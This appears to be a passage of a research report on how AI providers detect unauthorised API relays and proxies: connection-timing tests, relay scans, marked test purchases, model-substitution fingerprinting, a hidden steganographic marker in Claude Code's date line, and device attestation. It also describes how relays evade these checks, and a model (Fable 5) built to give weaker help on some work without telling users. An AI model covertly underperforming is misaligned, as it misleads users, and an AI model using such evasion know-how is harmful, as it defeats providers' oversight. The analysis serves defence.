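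The researchers then imitated the exits, repeatedly asked for servers and examined their certificates, which identify servers when they set up an encrypted connection. In eight months they found 3,900 backhaul addresses. They kept a rolling list for each service, because an address that belongs to a proxy service one month may belong to someone else the next.

They applied the list to flow records from a large national research and education network, which connects universities and similar institutions. About 80 per cent of the connected institutions had exits. An institution counted if it had even one exit, so large institutions were likely to count even if exits were rare among their devices. In a hypothetical case where one device in 10,000 was an exit, an institution with 16,000 devices would have an 80 per cent chance of having at least one. The traffic rose and fell with the week and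 the academic term, which suggests that most exits were students' and employees' personal devices.

The team and the network operator notified 72 educational institutions, and 47 replied. Some had found exits that nobody had knowingly installed, because the proxy software had come bundled with another program or had spread when a browser copied a user's extensions and settings to another computer. The team had studied programs that people are supposed to install themselves, so these replies cast doubt on the services' claims to source their exits ethically.

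An AI provider can't run this search itself, because it sees only the connection from the exit to its own servers. It would have to get the results from network operators or a company that buys them. Operators can also detect exits without a list of servers, by checking whether data a device sends to one server matches data it has just received from another. Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond RTT*, used this idea to identify devices running one large proxy service's software with over 98 per cent precision and recall (the share of real cases found).

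### Timing the connection

A provider can look for a proxy without outside help by timing the start of a connection. Before the client sends a request, it and the server set up a connection under the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which delivers data in order, and then an encrypted session over it under Transport Layer Security (TLS). In each step the server sends a message and waits for a reply, so it can measure the round-trip time twice.

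On a direct connection the customer's computer answers both messages, and the two times are almost equal. A residential proxy normally answers the TCP message itself but passes the encrypted session through without opening it, so the reply to the TLS message has to come all the way from the proxy's customer. Let *d* be the round-trip time between the server and the exit, and *p* the round-trip time between the exit and the customer, including the gateway. Then:

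TCP time = d

TLS time = d + p

gap = TLS time − TCP time = p

Chiapponi and colleagues published this test in 2022 as BADPASS. They classed a connection as proxied if the gap exceeded 50 ms, and reported very low false-positive and false-negative rates over several months of measurements on commercial proxy services.

Barnes and Vezich Tamayo repeated the test in a Stanford student project. They sent requests, directly and through a commercial residential proxy, to servers in Oregon, South Carolina, the Netherlands, Tokyo and São Paulo. The median gap was about 4 ms for direct connections and 246 to 265 ms through the proxy. As expected, the proxied gap hardly changed with the server's location, because *d* cancels out of the formula.

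In a separate, less reassuring experiment from the same project, 12.4 per cent of 953 direct connections between Stanford and South Carolina had a gap of more than 50 ms. The median gap was under 6 ms, but a provider using this threshold would have wrongly flagged about one connection in eight. A provider needs to test a threshold on its own customers before using it as evidence against any of them.

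Khan and colleagues exchanged findings with a travel-technology company whose bot-detection product includes the timing test. The test flagged scraping that the product's other rules had missed, including requests that had passed through the researchers' own machines.

Proxy operators can disguise the timing gap. Ali and colleagues found that the best earlier classifier they tried, which relied largely on timing, detected 99 per cent of proxied connections before the disguise and 8 per cent after it. They built a new classifier for websites to use, which detected 98 per cent of proxied connections and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2 per cent of direct ones. Scripts generated the direct traffic in this test, and real customers are more varied. Even a 0.2 per cent error rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. If one connection in 1,000 were proxied (an invented share), a million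 connections would yield 980 correct flags and up to about 2,000 false ones.

### Why timing stops at the relay

Unlike a residential proxy, an AI relay has to read the request to swap the customer's key for one from its pool, so the customer's encrypted session must end at the relay. The relay then opens a new session with the provider and answers both of the provider's timing messages itself.

The table compares four routes to a provider's server in the United States. It uses invented round-trip times of 20 ms between the server and a home in Los Angeles, 180 ms between that home and Shanghai, 190 ms between the server and a relay in Singapore, and 170 ms between the relay and the home.

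| Route to the provider | TCP time | TLS time | Gap | What the gap reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer in Los Angeles, direct | 20 ms | 20 ms | 0 | Nothing to find |
| Customer in Shanghai, through the Los Angeles home | 20 ms | 200 ms | 180 ms | A proxy, with its customer far away |
| Customer in Shanghai, through the Singapore relay | 190 ms | 190 ms | 0 | Nothing, though a relay is in use |
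| Customer in Shanghai, through the relay and then the home | 20 ms | 190 ms | 170 ms | A proxy, with the relay far away |

The distance between Shanghai and the relay does not affect any of these numbers. On the last route, the provider learns that the home in Los Angeles is not the true source, which is useful evidence against the account. But the gap measures only the distance to Singapore, so the customer could be next door to the relay or on another continent.

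Khan and colleagues came across another kind of relay with the same structure, a phishing tool called Evilginx that sits between a victim and a real website. The victim's encrypted session ends at the Evilginx server, which opens its own session with the website, so the website never connects directly to the victim.

A relay that opens its own session leaves a trace of its software. The first message of a TLS session lists the encryption methods the program supports, and analysts condense this list into a fingerprint. Khan and colleagues searched their traffic for Evilginx's fingerprint and found 286,037 matches from one proxy service, PacketStream. Almost all of them were PacketStream's own program contacting its own server. That program shares a fingerprint with Evilginx because both are written in Go. A provider that flagged relays this way would risk flagging every customer whose lawful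 software uses the same components.

In principle, a provider could also time how long a coding agent takes to return the results of commands it runs on the customer's computer. Those results travel through the relay to the provider, so the fastest response over many turns would put an upper limit on the customer's distance, as in the speed-of-light check. A slow response would not indicate distance, because the command itself may have taken seconds.

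### Who gets blocked

Blocking every address on a proxy list would hit many innocent people. *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services* (Muncaster, 2026) reports the Digital Citizens Alliance's estimate that at least 20 million US connections end up as proxies. The households on those connections use the same addresses themselves. Mobile operators put many customers behind one address, as Silent Push notes in *How Peer2Profit and Astroproxy Turn Your Bandwidth Into Someone Else's Product*, and an ordinary address can become a proxy exit within an hour. When an internet company reassigns a home address, the next household inherits its record of proxy use.

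The owner of a network may also be innocent of the proxy traffic leaving it. Layer3 Intel's *Residential Proxies Detected on White House Network* (2026) counted 236 sightings of proxy traffic leaving the White House network in 30 days, through 28 services. On most days the traffic came from only one to three exits. Blocking the whole network would have cut off everyone there because of software on a few devices.

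The timing test is fairer to these households because it applies to each connection separately. If the owner of an infected streaming box uses Claude from a laptop, the laptop answers both messages and there is no gap, while a stranger's request through the box shows one. But some lawful services also create gaps. Some satellite and mobile operators answer TCP messages on their customers' behalf to speed up connections, and Apple's iCloud Private Relay, a privacy service, uses a chain of proxies. An ordinary VPN usually forwards the TCP messages too, so it creates no gap, and a provider has to recognise it by its address.

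Providers therefore detect VPN users mainly by checking their addresses against lists of known VPN addresses. Many of these users are employees whose companies require a VPN, or people who want privacy on a hotel network. A provider that refuses all VPN addresses loses these customers, but one that accepts them all lets in anyone who uses a VPN to hide an unsupported location. A provider could instead check the account's other records when a request comes from a VPN address.

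Owners of infected devices need to know, because they can fix the problem. *Your Router Might Be a Criminal* (Jarrow, 2026) recommends a free Spur tool that checks whether a home address has appeared in a proxy network. The user has to switch off any VPN or Private Relay first, or the tool will check the wrong address. A provider that finds a customer's address on a proxy list could send the customer to such a tool before restricting the account.

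Travellers have a different problem, because the database may locate them correctly. A German customer on a business trip to Shanghai is in an unsupported region, and a Shanghai resident visiting Singapore is in a supported one. A provider that refuses the German customer's requests while she is in Shanghai applies its country rule as written. If it closes her account, it treats a short trip as proof that she lives there.

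## Finding relay services from the outside

A relay can hide its customers from the provider, but it still has to advertise to them and answer their requests over the public internet, so outsiders can find it without access to the provider's records. An outsider can't work out which accounts the relay uses without help.

### Scanning for relay software

Most relay operators install a ready-made program that answers web requests in a recognisable way, for example with its standard login page. A scanner contacts a very large number of addresses, compares each reply with those of known programs and records the matches.

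In September 2026 the security company Team Cymru published its scan results. Markovic reports that the company confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days and more than 80,000 later. The relays were spread across 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 per cent of them, so pressure on a single host would remove only a small part of the trade.

Of the first 10,867 relays, 9,456 ran a program called sub2api and 1,353 ran its predecessor, Claude Relay Service. A developer who goes by Wei-Shaw publishes both on GitHub. SOCRadar, another security company, describes sub2api as a gateway that splits paid AI subscriptions across multiple users. The program also bills each user and converts a subscription into API access. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid sharing and resale, so a sub2api server is fairly good evidence that someone is breaking a provider's rules. A server running one-api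 or new-api is much weaker evidence, because companies also run those programs for their own staff.

The mix of programs suggests that the scan missed many relays. Lenhard found one-api or new-api at almost every relay he examined, but those two programs can account for at most 58 of the 10,867. Team Cymru probably searched mainly for sub2api and Claude Relay Service. An operator may run both kinds of program, with new-api serving the customers and sub2api managing the accounts behind it, so adding the two groups together could count some operators twice.

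The figure of 80,000 is a count of servers, and one business can run several. A private relay that a developer set up for personal use counts as much as a shop with thousands of customers. The increase from 10,867 may reflect further scanning as well as growth in the trade.

A wider search that included every kind of gateway would also list victims of intrusion. Microsoft (2026) describes attacks on AI systems that could give intruders access to stored provider keys, and it advises organisations to list the AI management pages they have exposed to the internet. An intruder who takes over a company's gateway could sell access through it, and the scan would detect the gateway but not the intrusion or the resale.

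Some relays escape scans because they sit behind a content delivery network (CDN), a service that receives a site's web traffic and hides the site's own address. One of the 26 commercial sponsors on sub2api's GitHub page is a CDN built for relay traffic. Fifteen others sell access to models through relays, seven sell residential proxies and two sell accounts for AI services. An investigator can learn about much of the supply chain from this one public page.

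### From a list of servers to accounts

Team Cymru gave the relay addresses to the affected AI providers. A provider can search its logs for requests from those addresses and examine the accounts behind them. This works if the relay contacts the provider from the same address that its customers connect to.

Team Cymru's traffic figures suggest that few relays connect directly to Anthropic's API. The company looked at a cluster of 304 relays on rented servers in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong uploaded about 14 terabytes to these relays and downloaded more than 7. Only 17 of the 304 relays sent traffic straight to the API. The others may have used residential proxies or a cloud company's version of Claude, or sold other companies' models, and the traffic records may have gaps. Anthropic could use the address list to trace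 accounts directly at about one relay in 18 in this cluster.

The 17 relays uploaded about 81 GB to Anthropic and downloaded about 1.4 GB, a ratio of 58 to 1. That much uploaded data could come from large-scale automated querying, possibly for distillation, but Team Cymru could not see the prompts or answers and did not claim to have confirmed this.

Coding tools can produce the same ratio, because they resend the conversation history with every request. They also send parts of the customer's code, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* points out. Suppose a request carries 120,000 tokens, close to the median that *TraceLab* measured, and the reply has 500. The reply length and the sizes that follow are invented. At four bytes per token, the request takes 480 KB. A reply sent in one piece takes about 2 KB, for a ratio of 240 to 1. A reply sent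 in small fragments, each wrapped in labels, might take 100 bytes per token, or 50 KB, which lowers the ratio to about 10 to 1. The measured ratio of 58 to 1 lies between the two.

Distillation would often produce different traffic, because someone who asks short questions and keeps the long answers downloads more than they upload. But someone collecting records of Claude working through programming tasks would produce the same traffic as a programmer, so the ratio of uploads to downloads can't distinguish the two.

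The volume is also unremarkable. At 480 KB per request, 81 GB is about 169,000 requests. If all were sent within the same eight days, each relay sent about 1,240 a day, which a modest group of programmers with coding agents could produce. The 17 relays are also a small sample. They sent Anthropic less than 1 per cent as much data as customers uploaded to the whole cluster. Across that cluster, the ratio of uploads to downloads was only about 2 to 1.

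### What relays and their customers publish

The better-known relays are easy to find. Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026) note in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that resellers advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram. Community lists rank prominent relays by current price and uptime (Qian, ChinaTalk), while smaller relays come and go.

Some relays also reveal a lot by accident. Okta examined two English-language services. One was Poison Claude, the reseller that exposed its customer count on a status page. That page listed 872 of the 881 customers as active, so "active" probably means that the operators had not blocked the customer, whether or not the customer had used the service recently. The operators had put their main site behind the CDN Cloudflare but forgot to do the same for the server that handled requests, and its address led to a hosting company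 in Mumbai. Their website named Amazon's cloud business as a source of the free credit they pooled, which gives Amazon a lead to investigate.

The other service, Ecomagent, said it could sell cheaply because it used credits meant for startups. Google offers AI startups up to $350,000 in credit. A sample answer in Ecomagent's documentation had an identifier beginning with "msg_vrtx", which indicates that the answer came from Vertex, Google's cloud platform for AI models. But when Okta tested the service, none of the answers had such an identifier. The sample may have been out of date, or the service may have used several suppliers.

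The beginning of an identifier shows only the platform, but the whole string should be unique to one answer. If Google keeps a record of these strings and Ecomagent's sample was genuine, Google could look up the account that received it.

Okta passed its findings to Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Cloudflare. Cloudflare placed a phishing warning in front of Poison Claude's main site, but by 16 July 2026 it had declined to act against the service's other domain.

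Okta can also see parts of the trade that most outsiders can't, because it runs sign-up and login systems for other companies. At an AI video company that offers free trials, it counted more than 105,000 apparently automated attempts to register from 251 addresses between June 2023 and July 2026. The most common email domain was qq.com, a Chinese service, and some of the most common VPNs were popular in China. Okta thinks it highly probable that people in China were getting around the company's regional restrictions. Many Chinese people abroad also have qq.com addresses, so the domain would be weak evidence against any single customer.

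Relays can also be found through their customers' code, which is often public and has to contain the relay's address in place of the provider's. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used this to find what they call shadow APIs, which are relays that sell access under their own credentials without disclosing where the requests go. The researchers started with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. They identified 92 projects that called models through an API, and 21 of these used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the same addresses, collected any new ones from the code they found, and repeated the search until they found no new addresses.

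This search found 17 services whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Eleven of the services ran on one-api, new-api or similar software. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity operated 15 of the 17, and four services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up the study. The search favours relays popular with academics, since companies rarely publish code that would contain a relay's address.

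### Test purchases

A provider can go further than these outsiders because it holds the logs. In a test purchase, its staff or contractors buy access from a relay as ordinary customers and send a request that contains a marker, such as a long random string. The relay forwards the request under one of its accounts, and the provider searches its logs for the marker to find that account. A program can search for the marker alone, so nobody needs to read other customers' conversations. For customers whose text it doesn't store, the provider has to check for the marker as requests arrive.

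A long random string won't turn up by chance, so a match proves that the account carried relay traffic, though its owner may not have known. The key may have been stolen, or the relay may have been sending requests through a company's public chatbot.

Test requests are cheap at relay prices. The more important cost is the number of requests it takes to uncover a pool. If the pool has *N* accounts and the relay picks one at random for each request, *k* requests expose on average:

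accounts exposed = N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)^k)

For example, in a pool of 200 accounts, 200 requests expose about 127 accounts, because many requests land on an account that has already appeared. After 400 requests the total is about 173, and after 600 it is about 190.

The provider does not usually know how large the pool is. It can estimate the size as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking a sample, returning it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. Suppose one round of test requests exposes 50 distinct accounts, and a second round also exposes 50, of which ten appeared in the first. A fifth of the second sample was already known, so the first sample was probably about a fifth of the pool:

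pool size ≈ 50 × 50 / 10 = 250

With an overlap of only ten, the estimate is rough, and the true figure could plausibly be from about 125 to 375. The method also assumes that the pool doesn't change between rounds. If the operator replaced half the accounts between rounds, the expected overlap would fall to five and the estimate would double to 500. The rounds should therefore be close together, and the provider should not close any accounts until both are over.

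Both calculations fail if the relay ties each customer to one account, which it may do partly to keep the discount for cached text. All 200 requests from one test customer then reach the same account and expose only that one. To expose 127 accounts, the provider would need 200 separate customers, each with its own registration and payment, and so many newcomers might attract attention. If the relay keeps a customer on the same account only for the length of a conversation, the provider can start a new conversation for each request.

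The size estimate fails in a more misleading way. If the same 50 test customers take part in both rounds, the same 50 accounts turn up twice, and the formula gives 50 × 50 / 50 = 50 however large the pool is. Using new customers in the second round fixes this only if the relay spreads them over the whole pool. If it keeps them on a separate group of accounts, the provider has measured only that group.

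### Test calls against SIM boxes

Telephone companies have long used a similar test. An international call to a mobile phone normally travels through a chain of carriers to the phone's operator, which charges for delivering it. In bypass fraud, someone diverts the call over the internet to the destination country, where a SIM box, a device with many SIM cards, places it again as a cheap local call. *SigN* (2025), a paper on detecting this fraud from network delays, describes equipment that holds 128 cards and manages them remotely. Each card appears to belong to a local customer but carries strangers' calls, much as an account in a relay's pool carries strangers' requests.

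To make a test call, an operator calls one of its own numbers from abroad and checks how the call arrives. If it comes from a local mobile number, a SIM box carried it, and the operator now has that SIM card's number. According to *Bypass Fraud Detection* (2017), this method produces no false positives, but success depends on chance, operators have to test a huge number of international routes, and fraudsters have learned to avoid test calls. The paper gives no measured detection rate to support this assessment. It also lists two other main defences, profiling call records and limiting how many SIM cards one person can register.

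An AI provider should find the search easier, because relays advertise and it can choose which to test from public rankings. The other lessons still apply. A match is close to conclusive but a miss shows little, and a relay that recognises the tester can treat it differently from other customers.

A SIM box may use cards from a rival operator, and the company that made the test call then has to ask the rival to block them. An AI provider is in the same position when a relay reaches its model through a cloud company. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes networks of fraudulent accounts that spread their traffic across cloud platforms as well as Anthropic's own API. If a marked request went through Amazon's or Google's platform, Anthropic would probably need that company to search for it.

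No AI provider appears to have said publicly that it makes test purchases from relays. Some may do so quietly, since announcing it would alert the relays. Independent researchers have bought from many relays, but they can't identify the accounts the relays use because they can't see the provider's logs.

### When the relay serves another model

When a provider tests a relay by buying access, it can find the account the relay uses only if the relay sends the test request to that provider. Relays that swap in a cheaper model often send the request elsewhere.

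Zhang, Jiang and colleagues looked for such swaps at three of their 17 services. They tested eight models at each, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint here is one model as sold by one service). They mainly used LLMmap, a model fingerprinting tool that asks a model a fixed set of questions, measures the distance between its answers and those of known models, and names the closest match. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83 per cent), the closest match was not the model on sale. At three more, the right model was the closest match, but the distance was unusually large.

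The researchers tested LLMmap on endpoints they had built themselves, so they knew which model was answering. It wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest cases and missed 5 per cent of the swaps. With a 3 per cent false alarm rate, one would expect fewer than one false alarm among 24 endpoints, so the tool's errors can't explain 11 failures.

A test purchase could still have worked at most of the 11 endpoints that failed. At seven of them, the closest match was another model from the same developer, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a marker may well have reached that developer. At the other four, the closest match came from a different developer. GPT-5 at two services resembled GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model, GPT-4o mini at one resembled Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and DeepSeek's chat model at one resembled Google's Gemma 2. A marker sent to those four would never have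 reached OpenAI or DeepSeek. The study included no Claude models, so it doesn't show how often relays substitute models for Anthropic's customers.

A service can give poor answers without substituting a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash did badly on the medical benchmark at these three services, yet its fingerprint was right at all three. The researchers suspect that the services had turned off or reduced its step-by-step reasoning to save money. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) audited that setting at seven relays. One passed for all 20 models tested, and the other six each failed for some. In a few cases the relay had the model reason more than the customer asked. One such relay charged about five times as much for a low-effort request as a relay that followed the instruction. Changing the reasoning setting would not stop a marker from reaching the provider.

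Estimates of how common substitution is differ widely. BazaarLink's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) found signs of it at 10 of 171 reseller endpoints over two weeks, and repeated signs at only 2 of the 149 endpoints where it could check for them. The CISPA figure comes from three popular services, so each operator's practices are counted eight times. BazaarLink covered far more endpoints but probed each one fewer than four times on average, so it could easily have missed a relay that swaps models only occasionally.

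Relays that swap models only occasionally are also harder for testers to detect. Miao (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, offers a test that needs five questions and 250 requests to the relay. The test compares the distribution of answers with stored answers from the genuine model, and can estimate which substitute the relay uses and what share of requests goes to it. Miao also found that a relay's own settings can trigger a false alarm when the model is genuine.

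The share of requests that a relay sends to other companies' models affects how many accounts a provider's test exposes. If the example relay with 200 accounts sent 40 per cent of its requests to another company's model at random, 200 test requests would expose about 90 accounts instead of 127. The estimate of pool size would still hold, because it depends only on the overlap between the accounts that appear.

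A provider can therefore learn more by combining the marker with a fingerprint test:

| Marker in the provider's logs? | Do the answers match the advertised model? | Likely explanation | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An account in the pool carried the request | Examine the account, and check whether the key was stolen |
| Yes | No | The relay chose a cheaper model from the same provider, or changed its settings | The same |
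| No | Yes | The request went through a cloud company, or the relay altered the text | Ask the cloud company to search, or try a different marker |
| No | No | Another company's model answered | Repeat the test with other models and at other times |

Relays know that customers check whether they substitute models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues noticed websites that test relays for substitution, and sellers who display "model verification passed" badges on their price pages. A relay that wants to keep its badge has the most reason to use the genuine model for questions that look like quality checks. A provider could therefore make its marker more likely to reach the genuine model by hiding it in such a question.

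## Signals from the provider's own client software

A relay replaces its customers' network addresses with its own, but it has to pass on the text of their requests. If a customer uses the provider's own client software, that software can add information to the text before the relay receives it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the programmer's own machine, where it reads files, runs commands and sends the results to a Claude model. It can read the computer's time zone and the address of the server it sends requests to, which a relay's customer has to change to the relay's address in the settings. Anthropic's servers can't observe either one directly.

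Lawful gateways rely on the same setting, so a non-standard address alone is weak evidence of a relay. Anthropic's *LLM gateway protocol* describes this use of the setting for companies that run gateways.

The relay also has to forward this information. Claude Code attaches some technical details to each request as headers, which are labelled fields sent alongside the text, and the guide allows gateways to drop most of them. Newer versions can report in a header how long each command took to run. A provider timing a coding agent's replies could subtract that time, leaving mostly network delay. But Claude Code omits this header by default when it uses a non-standard address, so it is usually missing when a relay is involved.

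A few of Claude Code's checks, including one that tests whether a web page's domain is safe, go straight to Anthropic even when a gateway carries everything else. Such a call would show Anthropic the network address of the user or the user's VPN, but Anthropic would still have to work out which of the relay's accounts that person was using. Information in the prompt arrives under the relay account being used, and a relay can't leave out the prompt because the model needs it. This is probably why Anthropic put a hidden marker in the prompt in 2026.

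### The marker in the date line

Claude Code gives the model some background for each session, including a line such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." From version 2.1.91, released on 2 April 2026, it could change the punctuation of that line to carry a message, a technique called steganography. A web developer known as Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, published a readable version of the code. Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, found an ordinary date line in version 2.1.90 and the new code in 2.1.91 and in 2.1.196, the current version on 30 June. It worked as follows:

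1. If the user had not changed the address setting, or had set it to Anthropic's own API, the program wrote the normal line and did nothing more.
2. Otherwise it compared the address with a list of 147 domains and searched it for 11 keywords.
3. It checked whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi, the two used for mainland China.
4. It wrote the results into the date line. A Chinese time zone turned the hyphens in the date into slashes, and the address determined the apostrophe in "Today's".

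| Address in the settings | Apostrophe |
|---|---|
| No match | The normal straight one |
| Matches a listed domain | A curly one |
| Contains a keyword | A similar character meant for use as a letter |
| Both | A small slanted stroke |

The listed domains included those of Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance, and many that look like relays, such as claude-opus.top. The first entry, "cn", matched every address ending in .cn. Most of the keywords were names of Chinese AI companies and their services, and one, "xaminim", is MiniMax spelled backwards. Anthropic had scrambled both lists with a simple code that hid them from plain text searches but that anyone could reverse.

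Four apostrophe characters and two date formats allow eight possible lines, or three bits of information. Anthropic could learn that an account's traffic had come through a listed address, but not which of the 147 it was. A company gateway that matched nothing and was used outside China's time zones produced the same line as ordinary use.

Schmalbach read the code but did not capture live traffic, so he did not confirm that relays passed the marker on. Anthropic later confirmed to AFP that the mechanism checked the device's time zone and whether a request had passed through a domain linked to an unsupported region or a known problematic entity (*China warns of ‘security backdoor’ in Anthropic AI coding tool*, 2026).

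### Disclosure and removal

The Reddit user LegitMichel777 disclosed the marker first, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026), and Thereallo's analysis appeared on 30 June. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on X that the marker was an experiment, launched in March, to prevent account abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said the team had since added stronger measures, which he did not specify, and had been meaning to remove the marker for a while. It would be removed in the next day's release, he said. Tu (2026), in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码*, notes that Anthropic neither denied the technical findings nor explained why it had kept the check quiet.

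Baptista and Pan (2026) reported in *Alibaba to ban Claude Code in workplace over alleged backdoor risks* that, after the removal at the start of July, Alibaba decided to ban Claude Code at work from 10 July. Anthropic's rules already barred Alibaba's staff from using it. The Reuters journalists Li and Chen reported that on 8 July a vulnerability database run by China's industry ministry warned of a "backdoor" in versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 that could send users' location and identity-related identifiers to remote servers without consent.

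"Backdoor" usually means a hidden way into a system, and the published code gave nobody access to the user's computer. It did send information out without telling the user, which is the main complaint. The part of the complaint about identity is harder to match to the marker. It may refer to the user's email address, which Claude Code also gives the model in plain text when it has one.

### Enforcement against trust

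Anthropic's defence begins with its rules on resale and country access. HDFC SKY's *Anthropic Responds to China Cybersecurity Alert Over Claude Code* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that "Claude Code has never been available to Chinese users", although many developers in China were using it.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many of the accounts could pass for those of ordinary users. A marker in the text could expose an account even when its traffic volume looked normal.

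The critics mostly accept that aim. Schmalbach thinks Anthropic can reasonably try to stop unofficial routes, and Thereallo calls the feature weird rather than malicious. They object to the concealment, which Thereallo says "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe". Claude Code can read a user's files and run commands, so users have to trust it with far more than three bits. In *Claude Code 被曝用隐写术标记中国用户 引发隐私信任危机* (2026), a columnist on the Chinese site Huxiu asked whether other regions might get hidden checks too. The columnist had just lost one of two Claude subscriptions in a wave of account closures, but the timing does not show that the marker caused those closures.

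Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists the time zone setting among the technical data that a consumer's device or browser sends automatically. Few people would infer from this that a program was reporting the setting through the format of a date, and The Decoder found nothing about the check in the release notes. Whether the notice satisfied data-protection law is a separate question.

The complaint also came soon after a similar one about Fable 5, which Anthropic had designed to give less effective help with some AI development work without telling the user. After protests, Anthropic made the restriction visible and told Wired, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

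Thereallo suggested replacing the marker with a documented telemetry field. A relay could drop a separate field, so Anthropic had a technical reason to put the marker in the prompt. It had much less reason to hide the practice. Claude Code also puts an "attribution block" in the prompt, containing the program's version and a fingerprint derived from the conversation. Anthropic documents this block in its gateway guide. The company could have announced that Claude Code reports unofficial routes and kept only the list of domains secret. Some relays would then have looked for the check, weakening the signal sooner, but Anthropic would have avoided most of the damage to its customers' trust.

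### Whom the marker caught and whom it missed

This table lists what the marker would have shown for different invented users of Claude Code, worked out from the published code.

| User | Date line | Was the mark right? |
|---|---|---|
| In Shanghai, using a listed relay | New apostrophe and slashes | Yes |
| In Shanghai, using an unlisted relay under a neutral name | Slashes only | Yes |
| In Shanghai, using a VPN and Anthropic's own address | Normal | Missed |
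| In Hong Kong, using an unlisted relay under a neutral name | Normal | Missed |
| In Paris, using a listed relay | New apostrophe | Right about resale, wrong if read as a sign of location |
| Chinese developer in Munich, laptop still on Beijing time, using an employer's gateway | Slashes only | No |
| In Chicago, using a company gateway with "deepseek" in its name because it also serves that company's models | New apostrophe | No |

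The slashes were the weaker signal because they depended on a time zone setting and a change of address that many companies make. Chinese developers abroad were the most likely to be wrongly flagged. A match with a known relay's domain was much stronger evidence, but a match with "cn" or a keyword could also come from a lawful gateway. Thereallo thought the feature mainly punished "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things". That criticism seems fair for the time zone and keyword checks but less so for addresses like claude-opus.top.

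The marker could also support the signs of sharing described earlier. One person's laptop rarely switches between Shanghai and Berlin time several times an hour, so an account whose date lines kept alternating probably had several users. But a company with staff in both cities would produce the same pattern through its gateway.

Only Claude Code added the marker, so customers who used a relay with other tools did not send it. A laboratory collecting training data with its own programs would not have sent it either, so the marker was better suited to finding resellers than to stopping distillation. The marker could reach Anthropic even when a relay connected through a residential proxy, but not directly if the relay used a cloud company's version of Claude.

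Such markers are easy to defeat once people know about them. They were therefore useful for the 89 days between the release and the disclosure, when Anthropic could have compiled a list of accounts behind known relays. Shihipar did not say how many accounts Anthropic found.

### Proving that a program or device is genuine

A provider may also want cryptographic proof that a request came from its own program or from a particular device, which attestation can supply. *RFC 9334*, published by the IETF, the internet's main standards body, describes the general scheme. A device produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks it against a set of rules, and the service uses the result to decide whether to trust the device.

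Apple's App Attest, which app makers can use on Apple devices, is a concrete example. The steps below combine Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* with an explanation by the security company Guardsquare (2025):

1. The app creates a pair of keys in the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the device's hardware. The private key never leaves it.
2. The app maker's server sends a challenge, a fresh value that stops anyone from replaying an old proof.
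3. Apple's servers verify that an unmodified copy of the app on a genuine Apple device created the key, and the app sends the resulting proof to the app maker.
4. The app maker's server checks the proof and stores the public key.
5. The app can then sign any later request, and the server checks the signature.

The signature covers a hash, a short digest that changes if the request changes:

signature = Sign(private key, hash(request))

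valid = Verify(public key, hash(request), signature)

Requiring a signature with every request would help an AI provider against stolen logins. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* (2026) describes malware that copies a logged-in session from a victim's computer so that someone else can use up the account's quota. The copied session would fail on the thief's computer, which doesn't have the private key needed to sign requests.

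Attestation would also make it harder to fake the number of devices on an account. If 20 buyers used the official app on their own phones under one subscription, the provider would see 20 keys. Replacing a phone also adds a key, so the provider should count the keys active in the same week rather than the total over a year.

Claude Code computes a value for each request, which the server checks to confirm that the request came from a genuine copy of the program. The developer alex000kim (2026) found this check in source code that Anthropic accidentally published in March 2026. The check matters for relays that turn a subscription meant for Claude Code into general API access, because their customers' requests often come from other programs. But the user controls the computer that produces the value, so it is weaker proof than a signature from a key locked in hardware.

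Neither kind of proof identifies the person typing. A relay's operator can own a genuine phone or run a genuine copy of Claude Code and use either to send other people's questions. The proof also contains nothing about nationality or country. Apple warns that App Attest can't definitively detect a compromised operating system, and it recommends using the results as one input to a wider risk assessment.

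Many lawful customers could not supply the proof. Companies that buy API access write their own programs, so there is no official app to attest, and many coding agents run on rented servers without suitable hardware. A provider could reasonably ask for attestation on the flat-price subscriptions that resellers split, at least in its phone and desktop apps. For pay-per-use keys, it has to rely on information about the account and its owner.

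## Linking accounts that belong to one network

Test purchases, markers and timing gaps usually expose one account at a time, and a relay moves that account's customers to its other accounts until it has a replacement. Anthropic calls networks that recover this way "hydra clusters".

Suppose a relay has a pool of 200 accounts and the provider closes ten of them every day. If replacements take a day to arrive, the pool always has about 190 working accounts, so the relay's customers barely notice even though the provider closes 3,650 accounts a year. If the provider instead works out which accounts belong together and closes all 200 on the same day, the relay has no working accounts left. At ten new accounts a day it needs 20 days to recover, though a merchant with a large stock could supply them faster. A provider that knows how a network behaves can also recognise the replacement accounts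 at sign-up.

### Traits that accounts share

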